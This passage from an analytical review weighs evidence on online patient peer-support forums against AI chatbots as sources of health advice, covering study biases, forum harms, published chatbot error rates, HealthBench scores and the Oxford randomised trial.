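Part of the explanation is that people who gain nothing from a group leave it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 1,000 people join a forum and it helps 300 of them. A year later, 80% of those it helped remain, but only 20% of the others do. A researcher who surveys the remaining 380 members will find that the forum helped 240 of them, or 63%, even though it helped only 30% of those who joined. Researchers often recruit by posting an advert in the group, which probably inflates the figure further, because enthusiasts are more likely to answer.

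People also tend to join when they feel bad, and many would have felt better a few months later anyway. Average distress fell in both arms of the Danish cancer trial and of Dean's trial. In a study that measures members before and after, with no control group, all of that improvement would look like an effect of the forum. Three of the six peer-only studies in the 2004 review had this design, and researchers still use it, as Mählmann, Kerek-Bodden and Weis (2025) did in *Online peer support program for women with metastatic cancer*. Even without a control group, improvement doesn't always appear. Batenburg and Das (2014), in *Emotional Approach Coping and the Effects of Online Peer-Led Support Group Participation*, followed 133 Dutch women with breast cancer for six months, and Mills and colleagues report that the women's wellbeing and depression didn't change on average. Batenburg and Das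 suspected that such averages hide differences in how people cope with their emotions.

The choice of what to publish can add to the bias. Eysenbach and colleagues tracked down five dissertations, and only the one with positive results had been published as a journal article. Studies with stronger designs also tend to find smaller effects in neighbouring fields. The 2026 review *Youth peer-based mental health programmes and supports in low- and middle-income countries* found that non-randomised studies of support groups often showed larger effects than the randomised trials did.

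But trials can also make forums look less useful than they are, because they assign people to groups they might never have chosen. *Peer support of complex health behaviors in prevention and disease management* (2017) describes an online group for women with metastatic breast cancer that recruited 31 people from more than 900 mailings. These members took part on almost six days a week and spent about two and a half hours a week reading and writing messages. A trial that enrolled all 900 would have found almost no average benefit, even if those 31 had gained a great deal.

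The dilution is simple to work out. If a group helps the people who use it and does nothing for the rest, then:

effect found in the trial = share who use the group × effect on those who use it

In the Danish trial, 60% of those offered a group joined and posted at least twice. If the true benefit for these users was 0.3, the average benefit across everyone offered a group would be 0.18. If only 10% had taken part, as in the smoking trial, the average would be 0.03, which is too small for a trial of ordinary size to detect.

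Groups set up by researchers also bear little resemblance to existing patient groups. The Danish groups had between 2 and 18 members, and even the larger ones averaged only 3.5 posts per person in the first two months. Mills and colleagues mention a Long Covid group on Facebook with 66,000 members and 2,000 posts a month. If one patient in a hundred has had a particular side effect, someone in a group of 18 has about a 16% chance of finding another member who has had it. The Facebook group would have around 660 such people, plus years of old threads to search. Trial groups usually last one to six months, whereas members of existing groups had typically belonged for one to two and a half years. Høybye and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to groups that patients start on their own.

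Finding a comparison group is hard even for trials that send people to a real forum. Dean and colleagues decided against a waiting list because people on it could look up a support group themselves.

The trials are therefore good evidence that doctors shouldn't expect much from sending every patient to a support group, but weaker evidence about what keen members would lose if their forum closed. Keen members matter more for comparing chatbots with peers, because they are the people who would turn to a forum if they didn't use a chatbot.

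### Harm without a false claim

True posts on a forum can still hurt the people who read them. Someone newly diagnosed with cancer may read a thread about treatment and learn that three of the people in it have since died. Mills and colleagues found ten qualitative studies in which online groups improved members' mental health and twelve in which they made it worse, with some studies reporting both. Members described fear and sadness after reading about relapses, hospital stays, suicidal thoughts and deaths. Some used the group less because it made them anxious.

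Good news can also upset members. Women with endometriosis who were struggling to conceive found other members' pregnancy stories distressing. In Dean's trial, the main complaints about the forum included unflattering comparisons with other people, a lack of connection with other members and the risk of bad advice.

Members can also be unkind or fail to reply. Mills and colleagues report personal attacks and ridicule, frustration at waiting for replies, and people who felt like outsiders because nobody answered them. Some Long Covid patients resented members who had caught the virus while travelling against advice. A few people in other groups neglected their offline friendships.

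Nobody knows how common such harm is. In one study cited in the 2024 review of cancer survivors, 10% of participants reported more fear and anxiety. Eysenbach and colleagues found no reports of harm, but many participants had dropped out of the studies and their outcomes were unknown. Only five of the 29 studies in the meta-analysis by Croke and colleagues reported on safety. Adverse events in those five included suicide attempts and self-injury, which also happen among people with serious mental illness who have no peer support.

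In the Danish trial, people who posted more were more depressed, anxious and tired at 12 months. Posting may have made them feel worse, or they may have posted more because they felt worse.

Groups that promote eating disorders are a different problem because the support itself does harm. A pro-anorexia group may offer its members acceptance and understanding while encouraging them to starve themselves. Mills and colleagues cite research comparing these groups with pro-recovery groups to warn that benefits depend on what a group values. Members who feel judged elsewhere might rate such a group highly for belonging and support, so a survey could make it look successful. Trials of moderated groups can't measure this danger, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign people to a pro-anorexia forum.

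### Which benefits need a fellow patient

A chatbot can match a forum only on benefits that don't depend on the helper having the illness. The table sorts the main benefits of forums by what they consist of. No trial has tested all of them.

| Benefit | Needs a fellow patient? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the illness | No | A correct fact is equally true from any source |
| Preparing for appointments and using services | Mostly not | General guidance is enough, except for local knowledge of a clinic |
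| An outlet for feelings | No | People can write privately |
| Kind words | Partly | Anyone can write them, but some readers value the shared experience behind them |
| Practical tips | Partly | Anyone can pass on a tip, but only someone who has tried it can say how it went |
| Feeling believed and normal | Mostly | The reassurance comes from meeting others with the same symptoms |
| Hope | Mostly | Much of it comes from seeing someone further along who is coping |
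| Belonging and friendship | Yes | They need other members |
| Spotting unrecognised problems | Yes | Several patients have to report the same thing |
| Helping others | Yes | There has to be someone to help |

Practical tips are the hardest to classify. The woman with arthritis got the tip about bedtime doses from both the forum and the chatbot, but only forum members could tell her from experience whether they had felt sick the next morning or found the second month easier than the first. That difference hardly matters for a tip that is easy to try, but it matters more when she is deciding whether to switch to injections and wants to know what living with them is like.

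Peer communities also help their members feel normal, and a chatbot may be able to do part of this. It can truthfully tell someone that many people with Long Covid have the same strange symptoms, and that may be enough to stop them worrying that they are imagining things. But it can't provide the experience of being in a group, even online, where everybody has those symptoms.

Dean's trial comes closest to testing whether people need an audience to benefit from expressing their feelings. People who wrote for themselves improved about as much as people sent to a forum, and fewer of them dropped out (65% against 87%). The trial had no group that did neither, so we can't tell whether the writing itself did any good. Typing worries into a chatbot might have a similar effect, although a chatbot also replies, which could help or do harm.

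The benefits that depend most on other patients have the least support from trials. The evidence for belonging, hope and feeling normal comes mostly from surveys and interviews with self-selected participants. Mills and colleagues report that hope fell among women assigned to the unmoderated breast cancer email group, while women interviewed after a similar group said they had become more hopeful. Reduced loneliness has somewhat better support, from the trial of weekly chats, but three non-randomised studies found no effect on it. Chatbot users may still be missing a lot, because friendships take longer to form than most trials last, and a depression scale isn't designed to detect them.

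### Helping other people

Many peer groups are based on the helper therapy principle, the idea that people benefit from giving support as well as receiving it. *Mediating Effects of Emotional Support Reception and Provision* lists several ways this could work. Helpers may think better of themselves, find a sense of purpose, take their minds off their own troubles, and encourage themselves while encouraging someone else.

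Plenty of observational evidence suggests that people benefit from helping others. *Mechanisms underpinning effective peer support* cites a survey of 3,617 older people in which those who helped others felt more in control of their lives and were less depressed. This may be partly because people who are less depressed have more energy to help. Mills and colleagues found that helping others often had no association with members' self-esteem, optimism or coping.

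In *Comparing Standard Versus Prosocial Internet Support Groups for Patients With Breast Cancer*, Lepore, Buzaglo and colleagues (2014) tested the idea directly. They randomly assigned 184 women with anxiety or depression after breast cancer to either standard or prosocial online groups. Both kinds had a discussion board and six weekly 90-minute chats with a professional facilitator. In the prosocial groups, the facilitator also pointed out requests for support, encouraged members to respond and praised them when they did, and members wrote posts intended to help the others.

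Women encouraged to help others wrote about 74 supportive posts each, compared with 62 in the standard groups. But after adjustment for differences at the start, they ended up scoring 1.1 points higher for depression and 1.3 points higher for anxiety, on scales from 0 to 21. Anxiety fell in both kinds of group, from 10.1 to 7.8 in the standard groups and from 10.7 to 9.2 in the groups encouraged to help. These women also used fewer negative emotion words. Lepore and colleagues suggest that they may have kept their own fears to themselves to avoid burdening anyone.

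Women in the standard groups also helped one another, so the trial tested extra pressure to help rather than helping itself. It also included only distressed patients, while the people who answer most questions on a forum may be long past the worst of their illness. Lepore and colleagues describe another trial, in which some stem-cell transplant recipients wrote advice for future patients, some wrote about their own feelings, some did both and some wrote a neutral account. Among those with the most problems after treatment, doing both reduced distress more than writing advice alone. This fits the idea that helping is good for people who also have a chance to say how they feel.

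Someone who takes every question to a chatbot gives up the chance to help other patients. That may not matter to a frightened patient in the first weeks after a diagnosis, but it could matter more two years later, for example to a woman with arthritis who no longer gets sick from methotrexate and could answer someone else's questions about it.

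## How accurate chatbots are on patients' own questions

The net-effect formula also needs the rate at which chatbots give harmful advice, which the invented examples set at 5%. This rate can't be taken from exam results, such as the scores of at least 85 out of 100 that the best models in *InclusionMed* (2026) got on three tests of medical knowledge. Exam questions contain every detail needed to reach one right answer, whereas patients ask things like "How do you fix numbness?"

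### The HealthAdvice study

The most useful rate comes from *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, by the physician Rachel Draelos and colleagues. Their dataset, HealthAdvice, contains 222 primary care questions. They took 91 from a Google collection of common searches and found the other 131, mostly about children's and women's health, with a search engine. They kept only questions that ask for advice on diagnosis or treatment, such as how to treat pregnancy acne. They left out requests for knowledge, such as whether adults can catch hand, foot and mouth disease from a child, because bad advice is more likely to hurt someone.

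Between September and December 2024, the team typed each question into the public websites of four chatbots, with no extra instructions. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (15 of Llama's answers came from version 3.0). Physicians judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They marked an answer "problematic" if it fell below what a board-certified specialist would write. They also tagged it "unsafe" if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it.

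Physicians rated 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic, 27.5% of Gemini's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. The share rated unsafe ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.1% for Llama and 13.5% for GPT-4o.

Some of the unsafe answers were alarming. Several chatbots recommended giving babies water, which can kill young infants. GPT-4o suggested gently shaking a child's head to get playdough out of an ear, and Llama suggested using tweezers. Gemini told a breastfeeding mother with herpes that she could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast.

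All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 of the questions and problematic answers to nine, including one about what to do about bleeding in pregnancy. Their other failures were mostly on different questions. Someone who got a problematic answer would therefore have had a fair chance of getting a better one from a second chatbot, but might not have known which was better.

Only one physician judged the answers to each question, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. Claude's 5.0% represents just 11 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%.

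Draelos and colleagues didn't measure how often physicians give unsafe advice, though they expect the rate to be far below 5%. That is plausible for a patient's own doctor, but raters in the Reddit study by Ayers and colleagues judged 27% of physicians' replies to be of less than acceptable quality.

### Questions written to strain the chatbots

Nicholas Tiller and colleagues report a much higher rate in *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (BMJ Open, April 2026). They put 50 questions to each of five chatbots in February 2025. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 (in Meta AI), ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2.

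Tiller and colleagues wrote the questions themselves, on five subjects already prone to misinformation: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the questions resembled common searches and false claims that circulate online, and the team worded them to push the chatbots towards misinformation or inadvisable treatment. Examples include "Does 5G cause cancer?" and "Which supplements are best for overall health?" Another was whether women will ever beat men in an elite marathon, which is hard to connect with patient harm.

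Two experts rated each answer, calling it problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. They also looked for false balance, where an answer gives unscientific claims the same standing as scientific ones. They rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly.

Half of the questions were closed, usually with one correct answer, and half were open, usually calling for a list. The published counts and percentages give the full breakdown:

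| Question type | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (125 answers) | 75 (60%) | 41 (33%) | 9 (7%) |
| Open (125 answers) | 51 (41%) | 34 (27%) | 40 (32%) |

Grok had the largest share of problematic answers, at 58%, followed by ChatGPT at 52% and Meta AI at 50%, according to ScienceAlert. (BMJ Group gives the 58% as Grok's share of highly problematic answers. That would be 29 of the 49 from all five chatbots, so ScienceAlert's version seems more likely.)

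Tiller and colleagues accept that the wording of their questions may have overstated how common problematic answers are. ScienceAlert replies, correctly, that most people use the free versions tested here and don't word their questions carefully, but careless wording is different from wording designed to mislead. Some vulnerable people do ask which alternative clinics can cure cancer, so the study is good evidence about users who start from a false belief, but poor evidence about a woman who wants to know whether her nausea will pass.

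A third study, *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, collected 212 chatbot answers to real or imagined health questions written by 34 students and staff at Pennsylvania State University in autumn 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 140 of the answers, GPT-3.5 wrote 40, GPT-4o wrote 26 and Llama 3 8B wrote six. Nine physicians divided the answers among themselves and rated each from 0 to 5 for validity and harm. They judged 76% accurate (3 or more for validity) and 67% not harmful (2 or less for harm). The organisers had offered $1,000 to the participant whose answers got the highest harm ratings, which gave people an incentive to look for dangerous ones.

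### How the method moves the rate

The mix of questions has a large effect on how accurate chatbots appear. Tiller and colleagues found 19.6% of answers highly problematic, but half of their questions were closed. If four in five had been open, the figure for the same chatbots would have been about 27%. The choice of subjects matters too. Roughly a quarter of answers about vaccines and cancer were problematic, so the average for the other three subjects must have been about two-thirds. Testing the same chatbots on a different set of subjects could have produced a headline figure of a quarter or two-thirds.

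HealthAdvice has a milder form of the same problem. If half of patients' real questions were requests for knowledge, and chatbots never answered those unsafely, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers would fall from 13.5% to under 7%. Chatbots may give some unsafe answers to those questions too, but the example shows why the rate for advice questions is probably higher than the rate for all health questions.

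The strictness of the standard can change the figure just as much. Claude's rate in HealthAdvice is 21.6% when its answers are judged against a specialist's written reply and 5.0% when the same answers are judged for potential harm. In *Artificial intelligence in obstetrics and gynecology*, answers passed if they were at least "adequately complete" and "more correct than incorrect", and every answer from ChatGPT and Gemini passed. An answer with nine good sentences and one dangerous one could meet that standard and still be unsafe by HealthAdvice's definition.

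Two teams tested GPT-4o in the same autumn and got different results. In HealthAdvice, physicians rated 31.5% of its answers problematic and 13.5% unsafe. In the Penn State competition, physicians rated 15% inaccurate and 19% harmful. The Penn State set had only 26 answers, so some of the difference may be chance.

Omissions account for much of the HealthAdvice result. Physicians tagged between 18% and 22% of each chatbot's answers as missing important information. At least four in five of Claude's problematic answers left out something important. The most common fault was failing to ask the patient a critical question. Rates of false or outdated content varied much more between chatbots, and Llama's was over three times Claude's.

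Some of these omissions are clearly serious. Llama advised a parent to ask a child directly about suicidal thoughts, but didn't recommend the emergency department if the child said yes. Others are more debatable. When a parent asked what to do about a swallowed penny, the physician faulted GPT-4o for not checking that it was a penny, since a button battery can kill. A careful doctor would check, but every answer leaves out something it could have mentioned, so a rater who looks hard enough for omissions can fail almost any answer.

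*Evaluation of ChatGPT's reliability in answering questions about short stature* found that updates to ChatGPT improved its answers significantly, but that its recommendations to seek professional care fell sharply. Counting only false statements would miss this decline.

### Asking the same question again

Draelos and colleagues asked each chatbot each question only once, but chatbots usually word their answers differently each time. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the content changes too. They took 50 questions that patients had posted on an online consultation site and submitted each one three times, in fresh sessions, to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking.

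They ran these tests in April 2026 through both the ChatGPT website and OpenAI's programming interface (API), which researchers use to send questions automatically. In August they added ChatGPT Health, a health mode within ChatGPT, using GPT-5.3.

To compare two answers, they divided the number of items that appear in both by the number that appear in either:

overlap = items in both answers ÷ items in at least one answer

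| What they compared | Repeated runs, same access route | ChatGPT website against API |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages cited (GPT-5.4) | 17–18% | 10.9% |
| Websites cited (GPT-5.4) | 39% | 29.8% |
| Clinical concepts (GPT-5.3) | 65.3% | 61.5% |
| Clinical concepts (GPT-5.4) | 61.9% | 58.6% |

Clinical concepts are the diagnoses, tests, referrals and similar items that an answer adds to what the patient wrote. GPT-5.3 added an average of 6.7 on the ChatGPT website. Two such answers overlap by about 65%, so they share roughly five concepts, and each contains one or two that the other lacks. How the model was accessed made little further difference to the overlap.

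A different answer isn't necessarily worse, and Pu and colleagues didn't measure errors. But if one answer omits the warning about fever and mouth ulcers, a physician could mark it incomplete and mark another answer to the same question acceptable.

This affects how to interpret a rate based on one run. If a chatbot gives unsafe answers 5% of the time, it might always fail on the same 5% of questions, or it might fail a third of the time on 15% of them. The net-effect formula gives the same result either way. In the second case, though, a patient who asks again may get a safe answer, and an error about methotrexate might reach only some of the people who ask about it that week. This slightly weakens the earlier worry about one mistake reaching everyone.

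The access route made a bigger difference to how often the chatbot asked for more information. GPT-5.3 asked in 54% of runs through the API, 76% on the ChatGPT website and 91% in ChatGPT Health. GPT-5.4 asked more often through the API (77%) than on the website (52%). Most researchers use the API, so they may be grading behaviour that patients don't see. They can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the direction of the difference depends on the model.

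These figures also suggest that chatbots have changed since HealthAdvice, in which nearly all of them answered without asking anything first. This is hopeful but doesn't prove that the most common fault has gone, because a follow-up question helps only if it is the right one and the patient answers it.

Carers may not get the same product as patients. ChatGPT Health failed to activate for eight of the 50 questions, and all eight were about somebody else's health.

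### Health scores for the models of 2026

The models tested in HealthAdvice and in Tiller and colleagues' study are now outdated. The most widely used test for newer models is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations, some from patients and some from clinicians, and physicians wrote a list of marking criteria for each. Another model grades the answers, adding points for each criterion met and deducting points for content that the physicians marked as bad. A later test, HealthBench Professional, uses 525 tasks selected from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and chatbots, according to *MDIA* (2026).

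OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives scores out of 100 for five models. "Hard" is a set of difficult HealthBench conversations, and "Consensus" uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on.

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 95.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.8 | 32.0 | 95.1 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57.0 | 32.7 | 95.1 | 57.7 |
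| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 33.1 | 95.5 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 36.6 | 95.5 | 64.7 |

Astra's scores run from 36.6 to 95.5 depending on which questions and criteria count, so a single score is a poor guide to how often a patient would get bad advice. A score of 58.3 doesn't mean that 41.7% of the answers were wrong. In *Cura 1T* (2026), a team retraining the model Kimi-K2.6 found that it lost marks mostly by omitting required points, and much less by including penalised content.

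Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI adjusts HealthBench scores for length. It subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

HealthBench has a weakness that matters more for safety. Draelos and colleagues point out that it deducts points only for unsafe advice that a physician thought to list for that question, and there are endless ways to give bad advice. A chatbot that recommended tweezers for playdough would lose no points if no physician had listed tweezers. The criteria are mostly sound, at least for HealthBench Professional. *Position* (2026) checked that benchmark's 985 clinical criteria against medical guidelines and found that the guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28.

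OpenAI thinks leading models are approaching the highest score possible on HealthBench, given its imperfect criteria, and recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking further progress. The InclusionMed Collaboration dropped HealthBench in November 2026 because the eight models it compared had scores that were too similar. That left its collection of tests with none aimed mainly at patients and the public.

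The group used HealthBench Professional and broke down the results of its ten top-ranked models by what each criterion assesses. The table shows the percentage of criteria each model satisfied, weighted by importance.

| Model | Medical accuracy | Medical safety | Asking for missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.6 | 81.7 | 74.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 68.6 |
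| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75.1 | 80.8 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74.0 | 75.8 | 67.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 67.8 | 65.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 69.3 | 70.4 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66.5 | 59.4 | 55.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.2 | 61.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 65.1 | 64.8 | 57.3 |

(The 12 lower-ranked models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, Step 5 Preview, Step 3.7 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Pro, Qwen3.8 27B and Grok 4.3.)

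Seven of the ten models were weakest at gathering information, and poor information gathering was also the most common fault in HealthAdvice two years earlier. The questions came from clinicians, who know which details to include, so patients might well get worse answers. An answer can meet some safety criteria and miss others, so the safety column doesn't show what share of answers were safe.

Other evidence also points to improvement. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above those from older models and those written by physicians. They also found that it missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for context when it needed to. In OpenAI's tests on conversations where users had reported factual errors, GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol.

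References have been slower to improve. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, 18% to 50% of ChatGPT's references and 10% to 58% of DeepSeek's were fabricated, which a patient would discover by checking the sources. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

Current models therefore very likely give unsafe advice less often than those of 2024. But nobody seems to have repeated HealthAdvice with them, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

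### Which rates can be set beside peer error rates

Two rates are comparable if both are counts of the same kind of thing, judged by a similar test. Few of the chatbot figures have a closely comparable figure in the peer studies.

| Chatbot figure | What it counts | Closest peer figure | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthAdvice, 5.0–13.5% unsafe | Answers that could harm someone | 10% of heart failure replies (Farnood and colleagues) | Nearly |
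| *Dr. GPT*, 24% not accurate | Answers rated below 3 for validity | 14% of thread assessments (Cole and colleagues) | Roughly |
| Tiller and colleagues, 49.6% problematic | Answers that could lead to harm or useless treatment | 12% of allergy group comments (Høj and colleagues) | Only in counting whole replies |
| HealthAdvice, 21.6–43.2% problematic | Answers below a specialist's standard | None | No |
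| HealthBench, 58.3 for GPT-6 Astra | Points earned | None | No |
| Pu and colleagues, 65.3% overlap | Shared content | None | No |

Even the best-matched results are only loosely comparable. Farnood and colleagues checked replies about heart failure against guidelines, while in HealthAdvice single physicians used their own judgment to rate chatbot answers across primary care. Nearly half of the heart failure replies referred the person elsewhere, which is hard to get wrong, but the chatbots nearly always attempted an answer. The HealthAdvice questions were also short searches with no age, diagnosis or list of medicines, whereas someone posting on an arthritis forum normally mentions having arthritis.

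Answer length also complicates the comparison. GPT-5.3's answers on the ChatGPT website averaged 377 words. Suppose that a chatbot answer contains 20 pieces of advice and is unsafe 5% of the time, while a forum reply contains two and is unsafe 10% of the time. If errors are independent, about 0.26% of the chatbot's individual pieces of advice are unsafe, compared with 5.1% of the forum's. The forum's rate is twice the chatbot's per reply but about 20 times the chatbot's per piece of advice. The mental health and eye forum rates are per statement, so comparing them with a chatbot would require its rate per piece of advice.

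For a patient with one question, the fairest comparison for a chatbot's answer is probably the whole thread, since that is what she would otherwise read. If a thread has five replies, and each independently has a 10% chance of being potentially harmful, 41% of threads will contain at least one such reply. But readers can also see the other replies. When Cole and colleagues had people assess whole threads, the assessors concluded in only 4% of assessments that a reader might put their health at risk. The 2024 chatbots, at 5.0% to 13.5%, look much safer than forums when compared with the 41% figure and somewhat more dangerous when compared with the 4% figure.

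## Trials in which the control group used its usual sources

The error rates reported so far measure the quality of chatbots' answers, but a patient can misread a good answer or ignore a bad one. To find out whether chatbots lead people to better decisions, researchers have to give some people a chatbot, let others look things up as they normally would, and compare what the two groups decide. Bean, Payne and colleagues did this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, 2026).

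### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, such as what the patient was studying at university, because real patients have to work out which facts matter.

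Between August and October 2024, the team randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it answers) or a control group that used its usual sources. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group. For each scenario, participants chose a level of care and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. The named conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' lists.

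| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% confidence interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
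| Participants' dispositions compared with control (P value) | 0.683 | 0.560 | 0.861 | – |

The models alone identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right disposition 56.3% of the time. People using the models identified a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time and chose the right disposition at most 44.2% of the time.

The control group chose the right disposition about as often as the chatbot users did. Across all four groups, 43.0% of dispositions were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. The test statistics imply that each chatbot group was within two percentage points of the control group. But the margin of error on each difference is nearly six points either way, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

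The control group named relevant conditions more often than each of the chatbot groups (P < 0.001 for all three). Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The paper shows the control group's percentage only in a chart, but the odds ratio implies it was no more than about 48%. Control participants were also 1.57 times as likely to name one of the more serious "red flag" conditions.

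Accounts of the trial differ partly because it had two outcomes. The press release *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) calls chatbots less helpful than search engines, which is true for conditions. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) reports no advantage over other methods, which is true for both outcomes but leaves out the control group's lead on conditions. On their project page, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off not using chatbots" and then that chatbot users were "no better than the control group".

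The disposition matters more for the net-effect formula, because it determines whether someone with a brain bleed goes to hospital. The chatbots made no detectable difference to this outcome. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. GPT-4o's users tended to choose slightly more urgent care than the control group, but the difference could be due to chance after adjusting for the three comparisons.

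### How right answers got lost

Much of the accuracy disappeared before participants chose an answer. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user began with only part of the necessary information, and seven of those 16 users added more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

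Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, who had also said the headache came on suddenly, to get emergency care. A sudden onset is a classic sign of a brain bleed, so GPT-4o was right to react to it. But the other symptoms can also be signs of meningitis, so telling the first person to lie down was dangerous even though they hadn't mentioned a sudden onset.

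Missing details did not cause every mistake. One model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a user's message, although the user's trip there wasn't central to the case. In another conversation, a model gave a participant in Britain part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The rest of the loss came when participants chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others did better, including a user in a kidney stone scenario who guided Llama 3 to the right answer after it misread the symptoms.

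Tests without human participants would have missed most of this. For some conditions, the models scored over 80% on exam questions, while participants using them scored under 20% on the scenarios. When the team had GPT-4o play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and did poorly on different scenarios than the human participants did.

Better conversations might not have helped much with dispositions, however. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each of 600 people in Germany one of 27 cases written by real patients who had been deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw a ready-made answer from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, without having to describe any symptoms, and chose again. Comparing the two choices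 amounts to comparing advice with no advice.

Participants' accuracy was about the same before and after they used ChatGPT (54.8% and 54.2%), but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada. Participants became more cautious after using ChatGPT. They recognised fewer self-care cases (8.1%, down from 16.3%) and more emergencies (90.9%, up from 68.2%), although the rise in emergencies could be chance. Of the 36 who had been right before ChatGPT gave them a wrong answer, 22 stuck to their choice.

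Chatbots may not have had much room to improve accuracy. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that models working alone chose the right level of care 57.8% to 76.0% of the time, compared with 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. So even if everyone had understood and followed a chatbot's advice, they would have done only moderately better than by using their own judgment.

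### What the control group did

Most people in the Oxford control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. These are typical sources of health information. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey of 297 people recruited through Prolific, the website that also supplied the Oxford participants. In that survey, 98% used search engines for health information and 68.4% used health websites.

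The trial therefore provides very little evidence about peers. If Britons resemble the Americans in YouGov's poll, of whom 2% had turned first to an online forum or community, about six of the 301 control participants would have done so. The NHS website is also a demanding standard, and chatbots might compare better in a country where searches lead mainly to sites that sell supplements. Because everyone in the trial had some source to use, it can't show whether searching was better than nothing.

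The scenarios were a poor match for patient groups too. In all ten, participants had to decide what was wrong with someone and how urgently that person needed care. The woman with arthritis knows her diagnosis and wants to know about her tablets, a more typical question for a group of people who share an illness. A forum might do badly on the Oxford scenarios but still answer her question well.

Ethan Goh, a Stanford doctor quoted in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), points out that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about an invented case. The invented cases could have put the chatbots at a disadvantage even though both groups had the same ones, because participants couldn't tell a chatbot details that were missing from the script, such as whether the pain got worse after meals.

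The three models are also out of date, and so is the control group, because few searches produced AI summaries in autumn 2024. A repeat of the trial today that let people search as usual would be comparing a chatbot partly with other AI answers.

### Search results compared with chatbots' answers

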